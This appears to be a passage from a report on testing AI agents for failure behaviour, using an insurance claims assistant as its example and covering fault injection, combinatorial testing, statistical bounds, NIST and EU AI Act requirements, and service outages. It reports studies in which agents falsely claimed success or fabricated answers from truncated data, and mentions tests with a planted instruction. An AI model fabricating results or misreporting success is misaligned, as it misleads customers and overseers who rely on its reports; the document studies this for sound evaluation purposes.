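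If the insurer knows the actual probabilities and costs, it can multiply them, as in the earlier comparison of two versions of the assistant. Otherwise it can sort failures by severity first and use the other scores to order those of similar severity. The joint handbook of the US and German car industries replaced risk priority numbers with action priorities in 2019.

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) uses four severity levels from a US military safety standard to sort the alarms from an AI system that audits accounts. Failures at the top two levels go to a person, while marginal ones go to automatic tracking with occasional sampling. In a test of 220 runs on synthetic documents, fixed rules sent 243 findings to people and 10,210 to automatic tracking. This saves a lot of reading, but a serious failure that the rules mislabel as marginal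 could go unread for a long time.

The same test shows why a tester should first run the system without injected faults and repair what is already broken. Boston and colleagues planted errors in some of the documents, but the results looked the same as for clean documents because existing defects in how the system's parts fitted together disturbed every run.

### Faults that occur together

A standard FMEA assumes only one thing fails at a time, but real events can break several things at once. A storm can cut power to the price service and also send the insurer hundreds of dark, wet photographs, some from customers who have never used the assistant.

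*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks with one hazard and tasks with several. The hazards included a fault and an attack, in the form of a planted instruction. Of the failures in the combined runs, 18.9% did not appear in any of the matching single-hazard runs. Some of these may be due to chance, since an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time.

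The averages show less evidence that the hazards interact. Agents falsely claimed success in 27.4% of runs with no hazard and 61.4% of runs with all of them, but the rate was 59.3% with just one hazard, which concerned what the agent had authority to do. Agents mishandled the fault in 49.7% of runs when it was the only hazard and 48.9% when it was one of several. Testing one hazard at a time would therefore have given a fair idea of how often these failures occur, but would have missed some particular cases.

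Testers also can't reliably predict the result of combining two alterations from the result of each one alone. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) compared agents' success under pairs of alterations with the lower of the two scores for the separate alterations, and found that the lower score was not a good general estimate. Each comparison used only 16 tasks, so one task changes a result by about six percentage points. The researchers also left out many pairs that cannot occur together. For instance, if an error message replaces a tool's reply, there is no reply left to corrupt.

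A fault tree can help the insurer choose which combinations of faults to test. For a customer to receive two payments after a timeout, the confirmation must get lost, the code must retry, and the payment service must fail to recognise the repeated request. A tester who works back from the double payment will find this combination, which injecting faults one at a time may miss.

### Covering pairs instead of every combination

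Suppose the tester varies four conditions, each with three settings. That gives 81 combinations, which is manageable. Twelve conditions give 531,441, and running each combination once for 30 seconds would take about six months of continuous testing.

Pairwise testing reduces this number. As Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, define it, at least one test covers every possible pair of values. For the four conditions, nine tests are enough:

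| Test | Price service | Policy record | Photograph | Customer's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working | Complete | Daylight | Clean |
| 2 | Working | Cut short | Night | Typing errors |
| 3 | Working | Wrong format | Motorcycle | Mixed languages |
| 4 | Down | Complete | Night | Mixed languages |
| 5 | Down | Cut short | Motorcycle | Clean |
| 6 | Down | Wrong format | Daylight | Typing errors |
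| 7 | Out of date | Complete | Motorcycle | Typing errors |
| 8 | Out of date | Cut short | Daylight | Mixed languages |
| 9 | Out of date | Wrong format | Night | Clean |

Any two settings from different columns, such as "Down" and "Motorcycle", appear together in at least one test. But the table covers only 36 of the 108 possible sets of three settings. If the assistant fails only when the price service is down, the policy record is cut short and the photograph was taken at night, none of the nine tests will reveal the failure.

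How much it matters to test conditions in combination depends on how many conditions a typical failure needs. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, studies of conventional software between 1999 and 2004 found that most failures needed only one or two conditions and hardly any needed more than six. In a NASA database application, a single value triggered 67% of the failures, and combinations of at most three triggered 98%. NIST therefore considers testing pairs insufficient and recommends covering every combination of four to six conditions if strong assurance is necessary. Free software can generate the tests.

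SBA Research (2019), an Austrian computer security centre, warns that this approach does not cover problems of timing and more complex interactions. The tester must also choose representative settings. In the table, "motorcycle" stands for every unfamiliar photograph, but a photograph of a burnt battery compartment might give a different result. In much conventional software, one pass shows that a combination works, because the program would do the same again. An agent built on a language model might behave differently the next time, so each of the nine tests needs many repeats.

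*Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* suggests reporting the share of combinations that the tests covered. For the table above, that is all of the pairs and a third of the sets of three. Nobody has shown that the assistant works under the other two thirds.

### ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench*, published in January 2026, varied repetition, wording and faults within one experiment. It used 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each task ran twice under each combination of three levels of rephrasing and two fault levels (no faults, or faults on roughly a sixth of tool calls). Code compared the final state of the simulated database with the correct one.

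The agents used Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o, both first released in 2024. Each model was used with ReAct, a design that alternates between reasoning and acting, and with Reflexion, which also reviews its own failures before trying again. The total was 1,280 runs, including a separate comparison of fault types.

*ReliabilityBench* reports that Gemini succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording, 88.1% with the heaviest rephrasing, and 84.0% with rephrasing and faults together. It presents 96.9% as the result with neither rephrasing nor faults, but each combination had only 80 runs per model, and no number of successes out of 80 gives 96.9%. The figure does match 155 out of 160, which suggests that it averages runs with and without faults. The results therefore show the loss due to rephrasing fairly clearly (14 runs out of 160), but not the loss due to faults.

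The comparison of fault types is even weaker. *ReliabilityBench* concludes that rate limits do the most damage, based on success rates of 98.75% with timeouts, 97.5% with partial replies, 96.25% with a mixture and 93.75% with rate limits. With 80 runs of each type, the gap between rate limits and the mixture is only two runs, which could easily be due to chance. So could the difference between ReAct, which recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and Reflexion, which recovered from 35 of 52.

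The benchmark's author recommends testing more models and more realistic tasks, and estimates that testing for rare failures would take at least 10,000 runs. Varying wording and faults together is a sound design that testers can copy. But the results come from simple tasks and old models, so they are a poor guide to how often a current agent would fail.

### Repeated runs and the zero-failure bound

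The same agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time. In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. Where they could, they set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always choose the most probable next word. The results still varied. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations, which can change with the load on the server. These small differences can change which word the model chooses, and one different word early in a task can lead to a different series of actions.

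To measure consistency, the researchers calculated (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of successful runs, and averaged the results. An agent that always passes a task or always fails it scores 1 on that task. One that passes four times out of five scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Running a test once therefore shows little, even if the agent passes. Suppose the assistant goes through 30 simulated outages with no silent failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester finds the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

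p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system passes all 30 runs of a test, the tester can reasonably rule out failure rates above 9.5%, but not lower ones. A system with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of 30-run tests. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit, 10%.

| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
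| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In the experiment with verified tool calls, the wrapper left no duplicates in 25 runs of each task at the low fault level, but the true duplicate rate for either task could still have been as high as 11%. Even 300 clean runs would leave a failure rate of about 1% possible, and whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a failure would cause. A 1% chance of making a slightly low offer may be acceptable, but not a 1% chance of sending someone home in a car that may catch fire.

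### Why 300 runs may count as ten

The formula assumes that each run gives new information. Suppose the tester runs ten claims 30 times each and sees no failures in the 300 runs. If the outcome depends entirely on the claim, the repeats add nothing, so the tester has learned about only ten claims, and up to 26% of other claims could still fail.

Usually the truth lies in between. Statisticians estimate an effective number of runs with this formula:

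effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per claim, and r is the correlation between runs of the same claim, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If r is 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.5), or about 19 independent runs, and a failure rate of roughly 14% remains possible. When no run has failed, the tester cannot estimate r from the results and has to assume a value. Testing 300 different claims once each is safer.

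If all 300 claims meet the same timeout message, the test shows little about how the assistant responds to a differently worded one. The 2,100 runs in RetryRealistic, the experiment in which agents often fabricated answers from truncated data, came from only 30 tasks. Kaynar and colleagues gave each model each of 175 task-fault pairs three times. In 118 of the runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. A tester should report such runs separately, because a correct answer in one of them doesn't show how the agent handles the fault.

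Independence also matters when one agent checks another. If each misses 10% of errors, only 1% will get past both if their failures are independent, but 10% will if they miss the same errors. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the two rates without evidence of independence, and cite research in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

### Agreement between graders

All these calculations depend on the runs being graded correctly. Ordinary code can check whether the right payment is in the database. It is harder to judge whether a message to a customer disclosed a failure or hid it, so testers often have a language model decide and check whether a second model agrees.

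The raw rate of agreement can mislead. Suppose two judges each label 90% of runs as honest, choosing at random. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the runs without having read any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The random judges have a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

Kaynar and colleagues had two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same 216 runs in two ways. First, the models sorted the agents' behaviour into categories such as retry loop, drift from the task and fabrication. They chose the same category for 67% of the runs. The reported kappa was 0.58, which implies they would have agreed on about 21% of the runs by chance, since (0.67 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.58. Then the models compared each final answer with the known correct one and labelled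 it correct, fabricated or an honest failure. They agreed on 94% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.91.

The researchers conclude that testers should grade answers against known results, and they used this method for their main figures. This is good advice, but the comparison changed two things at once, because the second method also had fewer and simpler categories, and a run can plausibly contain both a retry loop and a fabrication. Agreement also doesn't prove the grades are right, because the model that produced the final grades, Opus 5.5, is also a Claude model, and related models may make the same mistakes. The insurer could have claims handlers grade a sample of the runs and calculate kappa between them and the model.

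### Simulation, replay and production

The tester also has to choose where to run the tests.

| Setting | Main advantage | What it can miss | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated services | Any fault, as often as necessary | Details that the simulation leaves out | Misplaced confidence |
| Replayed traffic | Real wording, photographs and records | Responses to anything the assistant did not do the first time | Exposing personal data |
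| Controlled faults in production | The whole system, including staff and fallbacks | Faults too dangerous to cause | Harm to customers |

Simulation is the only reasonable choice for a fault such as darkening every traffic signal in a city. The results depend on how closely the simulation imitates the real services. Kaynar and colleagues criticise simulations that store files as entries in a program's memory and return prewritten error messages. RetryRealistic uses real files and permissions instead, but its web service is a local imitation.

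In a replay, the insurer feeds last month's claims to a new version of the assistant to see how it handles real customers' spelling and photographs. But if the new version asks something the old version never asked, such as whether the car still drives, the recording contains no answer. The tester then has to invent a reply or stop the replay. The insurer must also disconnect the payment service, or the replay could pay last month's claims again.

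Causing faults in production is a form of chaos engineering, which Netflix popularized with software that deliberately disabled parts of its own service. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that engineers cause faults because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to study by waiting for them to happen. Production tests can also reveal problems outside the model. Pan and colleagues cite experiments that disrupted web requests and showed that an agent's reliability depended partly on the software around it.

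The insurer could block the price service for 1% of new claims during office hours, with extra handlers on duty and an automatic stop if the queue grows too long. It should tell the handlers about the test and mark each injected error so that nobody mistakes it for a real one. The software in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* adds such a mark to its injected replies. The insurer should not inject false prices or lose payment confirmations in production, because customers would bear the harm and have not agreed to take part.

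A test this cautious produces little data. If the insurer receives 3,000 claims a day, 1% is 30 claims, and even if all 30 pass, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%. The insurer can estimate the failure rate in simulation and use the production test to check whether the handlers receive the cases.

### When to test again

Test results apply to the version that the tester examined. Pan and colleagues recommend recording every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer hold. How much to repeat depends on the change:

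- **A new model** can change behaviour anywhere, so the tester should repeat all the tests that involve the model, including those without faults.
- **A changed prompt** can alter how the assistant reports problems. An added instruction to always give the customer a figure might turn announced failures into invented prices. Tests of ordinary code, such as the protection against double payments, remain valid if they don't depend on what the model writes.
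- **A new version of a dependency** calls for repeating the tests of that service, its error messages and its fallbacks. The tester should also check that the inventory's assumptions about formats and units still hold.

The insurer may not know when a supplier alters its data or a model's developer reconfigures its servers, as in the Claude bugs of 2025. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating evaluations over time even if nothing seems to have changed. The insurer could run a small set of tests every night and the full set every few months. After any real incident, it should add a row to the worksheet and a permanent test for that fault.

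A small nightly test set can detect only large changes. If an update doubles the rate of silent failures from 2% to 4%, the tester needs more than 1,100 independent runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Running both versions on the same claims with the same faults can reduce that number, because differences between claims then affect both versions equally.

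## What frameworks and laws ask a review to record

Whether the insurer must record its test results depends on where it operates and what it uses the system to decide. In the United States, the main general guide to reviewing AI systems is voluntary. In the European Union, the AI Act will require written evidence of robustness from December 2027, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk.

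### Seven outcomes in the NIST framework

NIST, the US standards agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The central part, *AI RMF Core* (2023), lists outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping identifies a system's risks in its setting, and measuring tests for them. Organisations can adopt some outcomes without the rest, and NIST does not intend the framework as a checklist.

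Seven outcomes are closest to failure testing. The last column applies them to the claims assistant.

| Outcome | What the organisation should do | Example for the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 6.2 | Prepare for failures in high-risk third-party data or AI systems | Arrange a second price supplier and decide who switches to it |
| Map 2.2 | Document the system's knowledge limits and how people may use and oversee its output | State that the classifier learned only from passenger cars, and when a handler takes over |
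| Measure 1.1 | Document the risks it will not or cannot measure | State that nobody has tested truncated policy records |
| Measure 2.3 | Measure performance in conditions similar to deployment, and document the measures | Test the whole assistant on real customers' photographs |
| Measure 2.5 | Show that the system is valid and reliable, and document how far this holds beyond the conditions of its development | Report accuracy separately for night photographs and new garages |
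| Measure 2.6 | Show that the system is safe and can fail safely, particularly beyond its knowledge limits | Show that photographs of burnt batteries reach a handler |
| Measure 2.7 | Evaluate security and resilience, and document the results | Block the price service and record how the assistant recovers |

Measure 2.6 comes closest to requiring a failure test. It also calls for safety metrics that reflect robustness, real-time monitoring and response times for failures. It does not mention documentation, although ten of the 13 outcomes in its group do. The omission is probably accidental, because NIST's introduction to the measure function calls for formal reporting of results. But an organisation that works through the outcomes one by one could demonstrate a safe failure without documenting it.

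Under Measure 2.6, the remaining risk must not exceed the risk tolerance the organisation sets for itself. If the claims assistant gets through 300 independent simulated outages without a silent failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. That is enough evidence for an insurer that tolerates 2%, but not for one that tolerates 0.5%. NIST also asks for measures of uncertainty with test results, so the insurer should report the 1% limit along with the 300 clean runs.

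Measure 1.1 covers gaps in testing, but only for risks that someone has identified. If the insurer does not know that both of its price suppliers rent servers from the same company, it will not record a joint outage as untested.

An insurer could read Measure 2.3 as requiring only a test on ordinary claims, because a thousand claims from an ordinary week are certainly "similar to deployment". That test could miss outages and misread prices, which are also part of deployment even if few occur in any given week. Govern 6.2 covers third-party data, such as repair prices, but not the insurer's own policy database, which can fail just as badly.

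Under Map 2.2, the insurer can document the limits of its own image classifier. The language model's training data are private, so for that model the insurer can realistically document only the conditions it has tested and the uses it intends.

Under Measure 2.13, a less prominent outcome, organisations should evaluate whether their testing methods are effective. For fault injection, this would include counting how many faults reach the agent, which the Princeton reliability study does not report.

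### The revision of the NIST framework

According to NIST's page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* (*AI RMF 1.0*, 2023), version 1.0 is being revised, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these subjects appears in the seven outcomes, so removing the references would not by itself affect failure testing. NIST was still working on the new version in late August 2026.

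NIST is also preparing more specific guidance. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a version of the framework aimed at operators of critical infrastructure. In August it published a draft on methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and invited comments until 6 October. The draft describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

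That approach suits failure testing, but it makes results hard to compare. If two suppliers each design their own outage test, the insurer cannot tell from their scores which product handles outages better.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act applies its robustness requirements to two groups of high-risk systems. The first, in Annex III, includes systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The second, in Annex I, is AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

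The claims assistant is probably in neither group. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not handling motor claims. If the same insurer built an assistant that assessed life insurance applicants to set their premiums, that system would be high-risk.

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes this postponement as the amendment's most significant change. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

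The Commission originally proposed to tie the start of these duties to the readiness of supporting measures such as technical standards. Lawmakers replaced this link with fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The duties will therefore begin on schedule even if the standard meant to explain robustness is late.

### Errors, faults and inconsistencies

The main requirement, in Article 15(4), is that high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The paragraph allows redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as a way to achieve robustness, but does not require a fallback. A copy from late August 2026 on artificialintelligenceact.eu has the same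 wording, so the July amendment appears not to have changed it.

Suppose the premium assistant fetches applicants' medical histories from an outside database. The paragraph clearly covers the database going down, which is a fault in the environment. It also clearly covers an applicant entering her weight in pounds where the form expects kilograms, which is an error arising from interaction with a person.

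The case of an applicant with a disease that never appeared in the training data is harder to describe as an error, fault or inconsistency, because her record may be complete and correct. A lawyer or an engineer could argue that the gap in the training data is the fault. Recital 75, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, gives this argument some support. The text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75* adds "unexpected situations" to the list. It also suggests mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. But recitals help to interpret the law and create no duties of their own.

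Article 15 lists specific kinds of attack in paragraph 5: manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. It has no equivalent list for accidental faults. A provider (the Act's term for whoever develops a system and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name) can therefore learn from the law which kinds of attack to consider, but not whether to test for timeouts, truncated records or changed units.

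The phrase "as resilient as possible" sets no level that a tester could check. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act does not clearly define these three terms. Paragraph 2 of the article requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that lawmakers knew these were missing.

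Two public bodies have tried to make the article more practical. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, covers resistance to errors, redundancy and backup plans, and systems that continue to learn. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the article into yes-or-no checks. One is whether somebody has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. A provider could truthfully answer yes even if the tests were very mild or the system failed them.

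### Instructions for users and files for authorities

The Act puts information about robustness into two documents. The instructions for use go to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The technical documentation is for the authorities and assessment bodies that check whether the system complies. An insurer that buys a premium assistant would normally receive only the instructions.

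According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect. They must also describe "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect these levels. If the provider's tests show that the premium assistant makes up diagnoses when it receives a truncated medical record, the instructions must describe that circumstance.

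The wording is less clear about a provider that never ran the test. Read literally, it covers only circumstances that are both known and foreseeable, so a provider that knows of none would have nothing to disclose. The next item in the list covers "known or foreseeable" circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that hadn't run the test would find it harder to claim ignorance under that item, particularly now that experiments such as RetryRealistic have shown how often agents mishandle truncated data.

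Article 13 also requires specifications for the input data "when appropriate". The insurer could learn from these that weights must be in kilograms or that the assistant reads only records in German, but not necessarily what happens when an input breaks the specification.

The technical documentation goes further. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists its minimum contents, as far as they apply to a given system. Several items matter for failure testing:

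- how the system interacts with hardware and software outside it
- the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data and the metrics for robustness
- test logs, and all test reports, with dates and the signatures of those responsible
- foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk
- the reasons why the chosen performance metrics are appropriate
- changes to the system over its lifetime

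The first item is in effect a partial inventory of dependencies. The third would be valuable to an inspector, because a provider that injected faults must include the failed tests as well as the successful ones. But it covers only tests that were run, so a provider that never tested truncated records has no report to file. Annex IV also has no equivalent of Measure 1.1, in which NIST asks organisations to document what they did not measure. The provider would have to reveal the gap indirectly, through its description of the test data or of the system's limitations.

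### The missing European standard on robustness

A harmonised standard could supply the missing detail. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the European Commission's request. As its *General FAQ* explains, the Commission then reviews each one and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits a reference to it for publication in the EU's Official Journal. Providers that follow such a standard gain a presumption of conformity, so authorities assume they meet the matching legal requirement unless evidence suggests otherwise.

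Work on the robustness standard has gone slowly. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to make the main AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group for six of the most delayed standards. At that time, the draft EN 18229-2 covered both accuracy and robustness. Comments on it closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry for the draft (ISS, *prSRPS EN 18229-2*, 2025).

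By July 2026, the same number belonged to a draft on transparency, and robustness was no longer among the main drafts listed in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both Part 4, on accuracy, and a separate Part 5, on robustness. The committee seems to have split the earlier draft in two and opened a new project for each half.

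A standard that began as a new project in August is unlikely to be ready by the end of that year, although the drafters may be able to reuse much of the old text. The Annex III duties apply just under 16 months after the project's start, and the drafters and the Commission both have to finish their work by then, including the Commission's review.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first harmonised standard for the Act to appear in the Official Journal. The Commission announced this on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who follow the standard are presumed to conform with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. This presumption does not cover robustness under Article 15. Until a robustness standard exists, Annex IV requires providers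 to describe in detail how they met the robustness requirement by other means.

### International standards

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, already have a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Its second part covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of sampling. For a small image classifier, a proof might establish that changing a particular photograph's brightness by up to 5% never alters its grade. That is a stronger guarantee than any number of passed tests, but it holds only for that photograph and that kind of change. A proof about a network also can't show what the claims assistant does when its policy database fails.

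ISO/IEC 25059 sets out a quality model, a structured list of properties to evaluate in an AI system, including robustness. According to Portail Qualité, the standard was under development in July 2026, which in this case means a new edition. So were the 42119 series on testing AI and the 22440 series on functional safety, which deals with hazards from malfunctioning equipment. These two series are the most likely to help a tester choose faults, but neither was finished.

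ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known certificate in this field, covers a company's management system for AI. An auditor checks how the company governs its AI, for example whether it assigns responsibilities and reviews risks. A supplier can hold this certificate and still sell an assistant that invents prices during an outage, so the insurer should also ask for test results.

### Fault tests for automated driving

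Carmakers already face more specific rules. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on motorways while the driver stays ready to take over. A manufacturer seeking approval has to document how the system behaves when something fails. Before granting approval, the authority examines this analysis and then checks how the system reacts to a simulated failure in an individual unit, a test known as fault injection.

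It also requires the system to ask the driver to take over when the system can no longer continue. If the driver does not respond, the car must begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the request. A tester can measure that interval, but not whether a system is "as resilient as possible".

The usual manoeuvre slows the car to a stop in its lane with the hazard lights on, which may not be safe on a fast road. The regulation is also written for cars with someone in the driver's seat, so it does not settle what an empty robotaxi should do. California's regulators took up that problem after the San Francisco blackout.

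Rules that list specific faults are easier to write for one kind of product. Lane-keeping systems, for example, have similar sensors, brakes and steering, and can cause harm in similar ways. The AI Act covers uses ranging from exam grading to medical devices, so a single list of faults would be too long for some providers and irrelevant to others. The detail is better put into standards for particular uses, but this doesn't help providers until those standards exist.

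### The three conditions compared

In this table, "named" means the text refers to the condition in recognisable terms, and "implied" means the text's general wording is broad enough to include it.

| Text | Partial outage | Malformed input | Unfamiliar input | Test or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Named for third-party data and AI systems, otherwise implied | Implied by "robustness" | Named, as "knowledge limits" | None, apart from the organisation's own risk tolerance |
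| AI Act, Article 15 | Implied by "faults" | Implied by "errors" and "inconsistencies" | Absent, though Recital 75 implies it | None |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Implied by "circumstances" | Implied by input specifications | Implied by "circumstances" | None |
| AI Act, Annex IV | Implied by interaction with outside software | Implied by input specifications | Implied by "limitations in performance" | None (the provider reports its own tests) |
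| UN Regulation No. 157 | Named, as the failure of a unit | Implied by simulated fault signals | Implied by unplanned events, such as missing lane markings | Simulated failure, and a time limit for the driver's response |

The NIST framework is clearest about unfamiliar inputs, the area where Article 15 of the Act is weakest. Neither document mentions malformed inputs directly, although any system that exchanges data with another can receive them.

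The last column matters most in practice because the choice of fault can decide the result. In RetryRealistic, the same agents fabricated answers more than twice as often with truncated data as after a timeout. A provider that injected only timeouts could therefore look much more robust than a competitor that also truncated its records, even though the competitor ran the better test and both followed the wording of Measure 2.7 and Annex IV.

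Regulators have a reason to avoid a fixed list of faults, because developers would prepare for exactly those faults and the test would gradually lose its value, as happened with the blurred and noisy pictures in ImageNet-C. A short compulsory list could still stop providers from testing only the mildest faults, if they also had to add faults specific to their own system. The list could sensibly include the loss of each outside service, a reply with missing rows, and a valid number in the wrong unit, since all three can occur in almost any system that depends on outside data.

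### What system cards can add

An insurer that builds on another company's language model also relies on what the developer publishes. Many large developers release a new model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks and test results. Some cards include failure tests. For the GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI tested whether the model was honest when its browsing tools did not work and when a question referred to a missing image. GPT-5 answered confidently about the missing image 9% of the time, compared with about 87% for o3, an earlier model.

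The first of these tests simulates an outage and the second an incomplete input. Both measure silent failures directly, but a missing image is easier to notice than a few missing rows, so a low rate of silent failures with missing images is weak evidence that a model would flag truncated data. Neither test uses unfamiliar inputs, and the figures may not hold for the models that have replaced GPT-5.

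Even a card that covered all three conditions would describe the model with the developer's own tools and instructions. It could not include the insurer's retry code, price limits or the number of handlers on duty. The insurer can use a card to compare models and find faults worth injecting, but the evidence that NIST and the AI Act call for has to come from the system the insurer deploys.

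## Why failure behaviour should be on record, and what a useful record says

The NIST framework is voluntary and the AI Act probably doesn't cover motor claims, so the insurer may have no legal duty to record how its claims assistant fails. The case for doing so has to stand without the law. It has four steps:

1. A system's results in normal conditions do not determine what it does under faults.
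2. Outages, malformed inputs and unfamiliar inputs will occur in use.
3. The people who deploy or oversee a system can design fallbacks, limits and supervision only for behaviour they know about.
4. Developers and testers can discover that behaviour more cheaply than the people it affects.

If all this is true, a review that leaves out failure behaviour cannot support the claim that a system is trustworthy for that use, even if the system is reliable.

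### Normal results and behaviour under faults

In RetryRealistic, DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly in 67.6% of runs with a planned fault and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 62.9%, but DeepSeek fabricated in 5.5% and Haiku in 19.0%. When they did not get the right answer, DeepSeek asserted a wrong one about one time in six and Haiku about half the time. At the invented costs used earlier ($20 for a handover and $600 for a wrong offer), failures would cost about $38 per faulted claim with DeepSeek and $118 with Haiku.

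These figures show that an agent's rate of recovery is a poor guide to what it does when it fails to recover. People often use such figures to support broader claims, but Kaynar and colleagues published no fault-free results, so the two agents may not have been equally good in normal conditions.

Cloudflare's outage is a clearer example, because two versions of its proxy had both worked normally but failed in different ways. The same could happen with two claims assistants that have the same model and prompt but differ in one line of code. When the price service times out, one writes a zero into the repair-cost field and the other calls a handler. They would get identical scores on any accuracy test in which the service works.

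A model's ability under normal conditions is still some evidence of how it will handle failures. Rabanser and colleagues found that robustness generally improves with model size, and most of their agents scored near the maximum under injected faults, although that test was probably mild. In RetryRealistic, the weakest model also fabricated the most. An insurer can reasonably expect a strong model to fail less often than a weak one, but it can't tell from accuracy which of two strong models will invent a price.

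### How often AI services fail

Public data on outages are fairly good, at least for the large AI companies. According to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), Anthropic reported that its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, was available about 99.05% of the time in the 90 days to late April 2026. The institute calls this substandard for business services. Anthropic's status page listed 99.17% on 10 June (Anthropic, 2026), and a later copy listed 99.46% on 26 August (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's status page (2026) covers December 2025 to March 2026.

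| Service | Period | Available | Time lost in 90 days at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | 90 days to late April 2026 | 99.05% | 20.5 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 17.9 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 11.7 hours |
| OpenAI APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 13 minutes |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 1.9 hours |

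The table does not rank the companies fairly, because each measures its own availability. OpenAI also warns that its figures combine all models, subscription levels and types of error, so an individual customer's availability may differ. On 4 February 2026, within the period for which OpenAI reported 99.91% availability, Americans filed 55,039 problem reports about ChatGPT on Downdetector, a website that collects such reports. That number comes from InfoCom's *Η Ookla καταγράφει αύξηση στις διακοπές λειτουργίας των εφαρμογών AI* (2026), which summarises an analysis by Ookla, a company that measures internet services.

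Many of the incidents are partial. Anthropic's August page has entries on 10 of the 15 days it shows, most of them about errors with particular models or trouble logging in. On 20 August, Claude's connections to Google's documents and spreadsheets failed while the core functions kept working. An assistant that reads policies from a spreadsheet would still have had its language model but could not have read the policies. On 14 August, an invalid security certificate kept users from reaching the status page, and Anthropic took about three hours to fix it. An insurer that relied on the page to detect outages could not have done so during that time.

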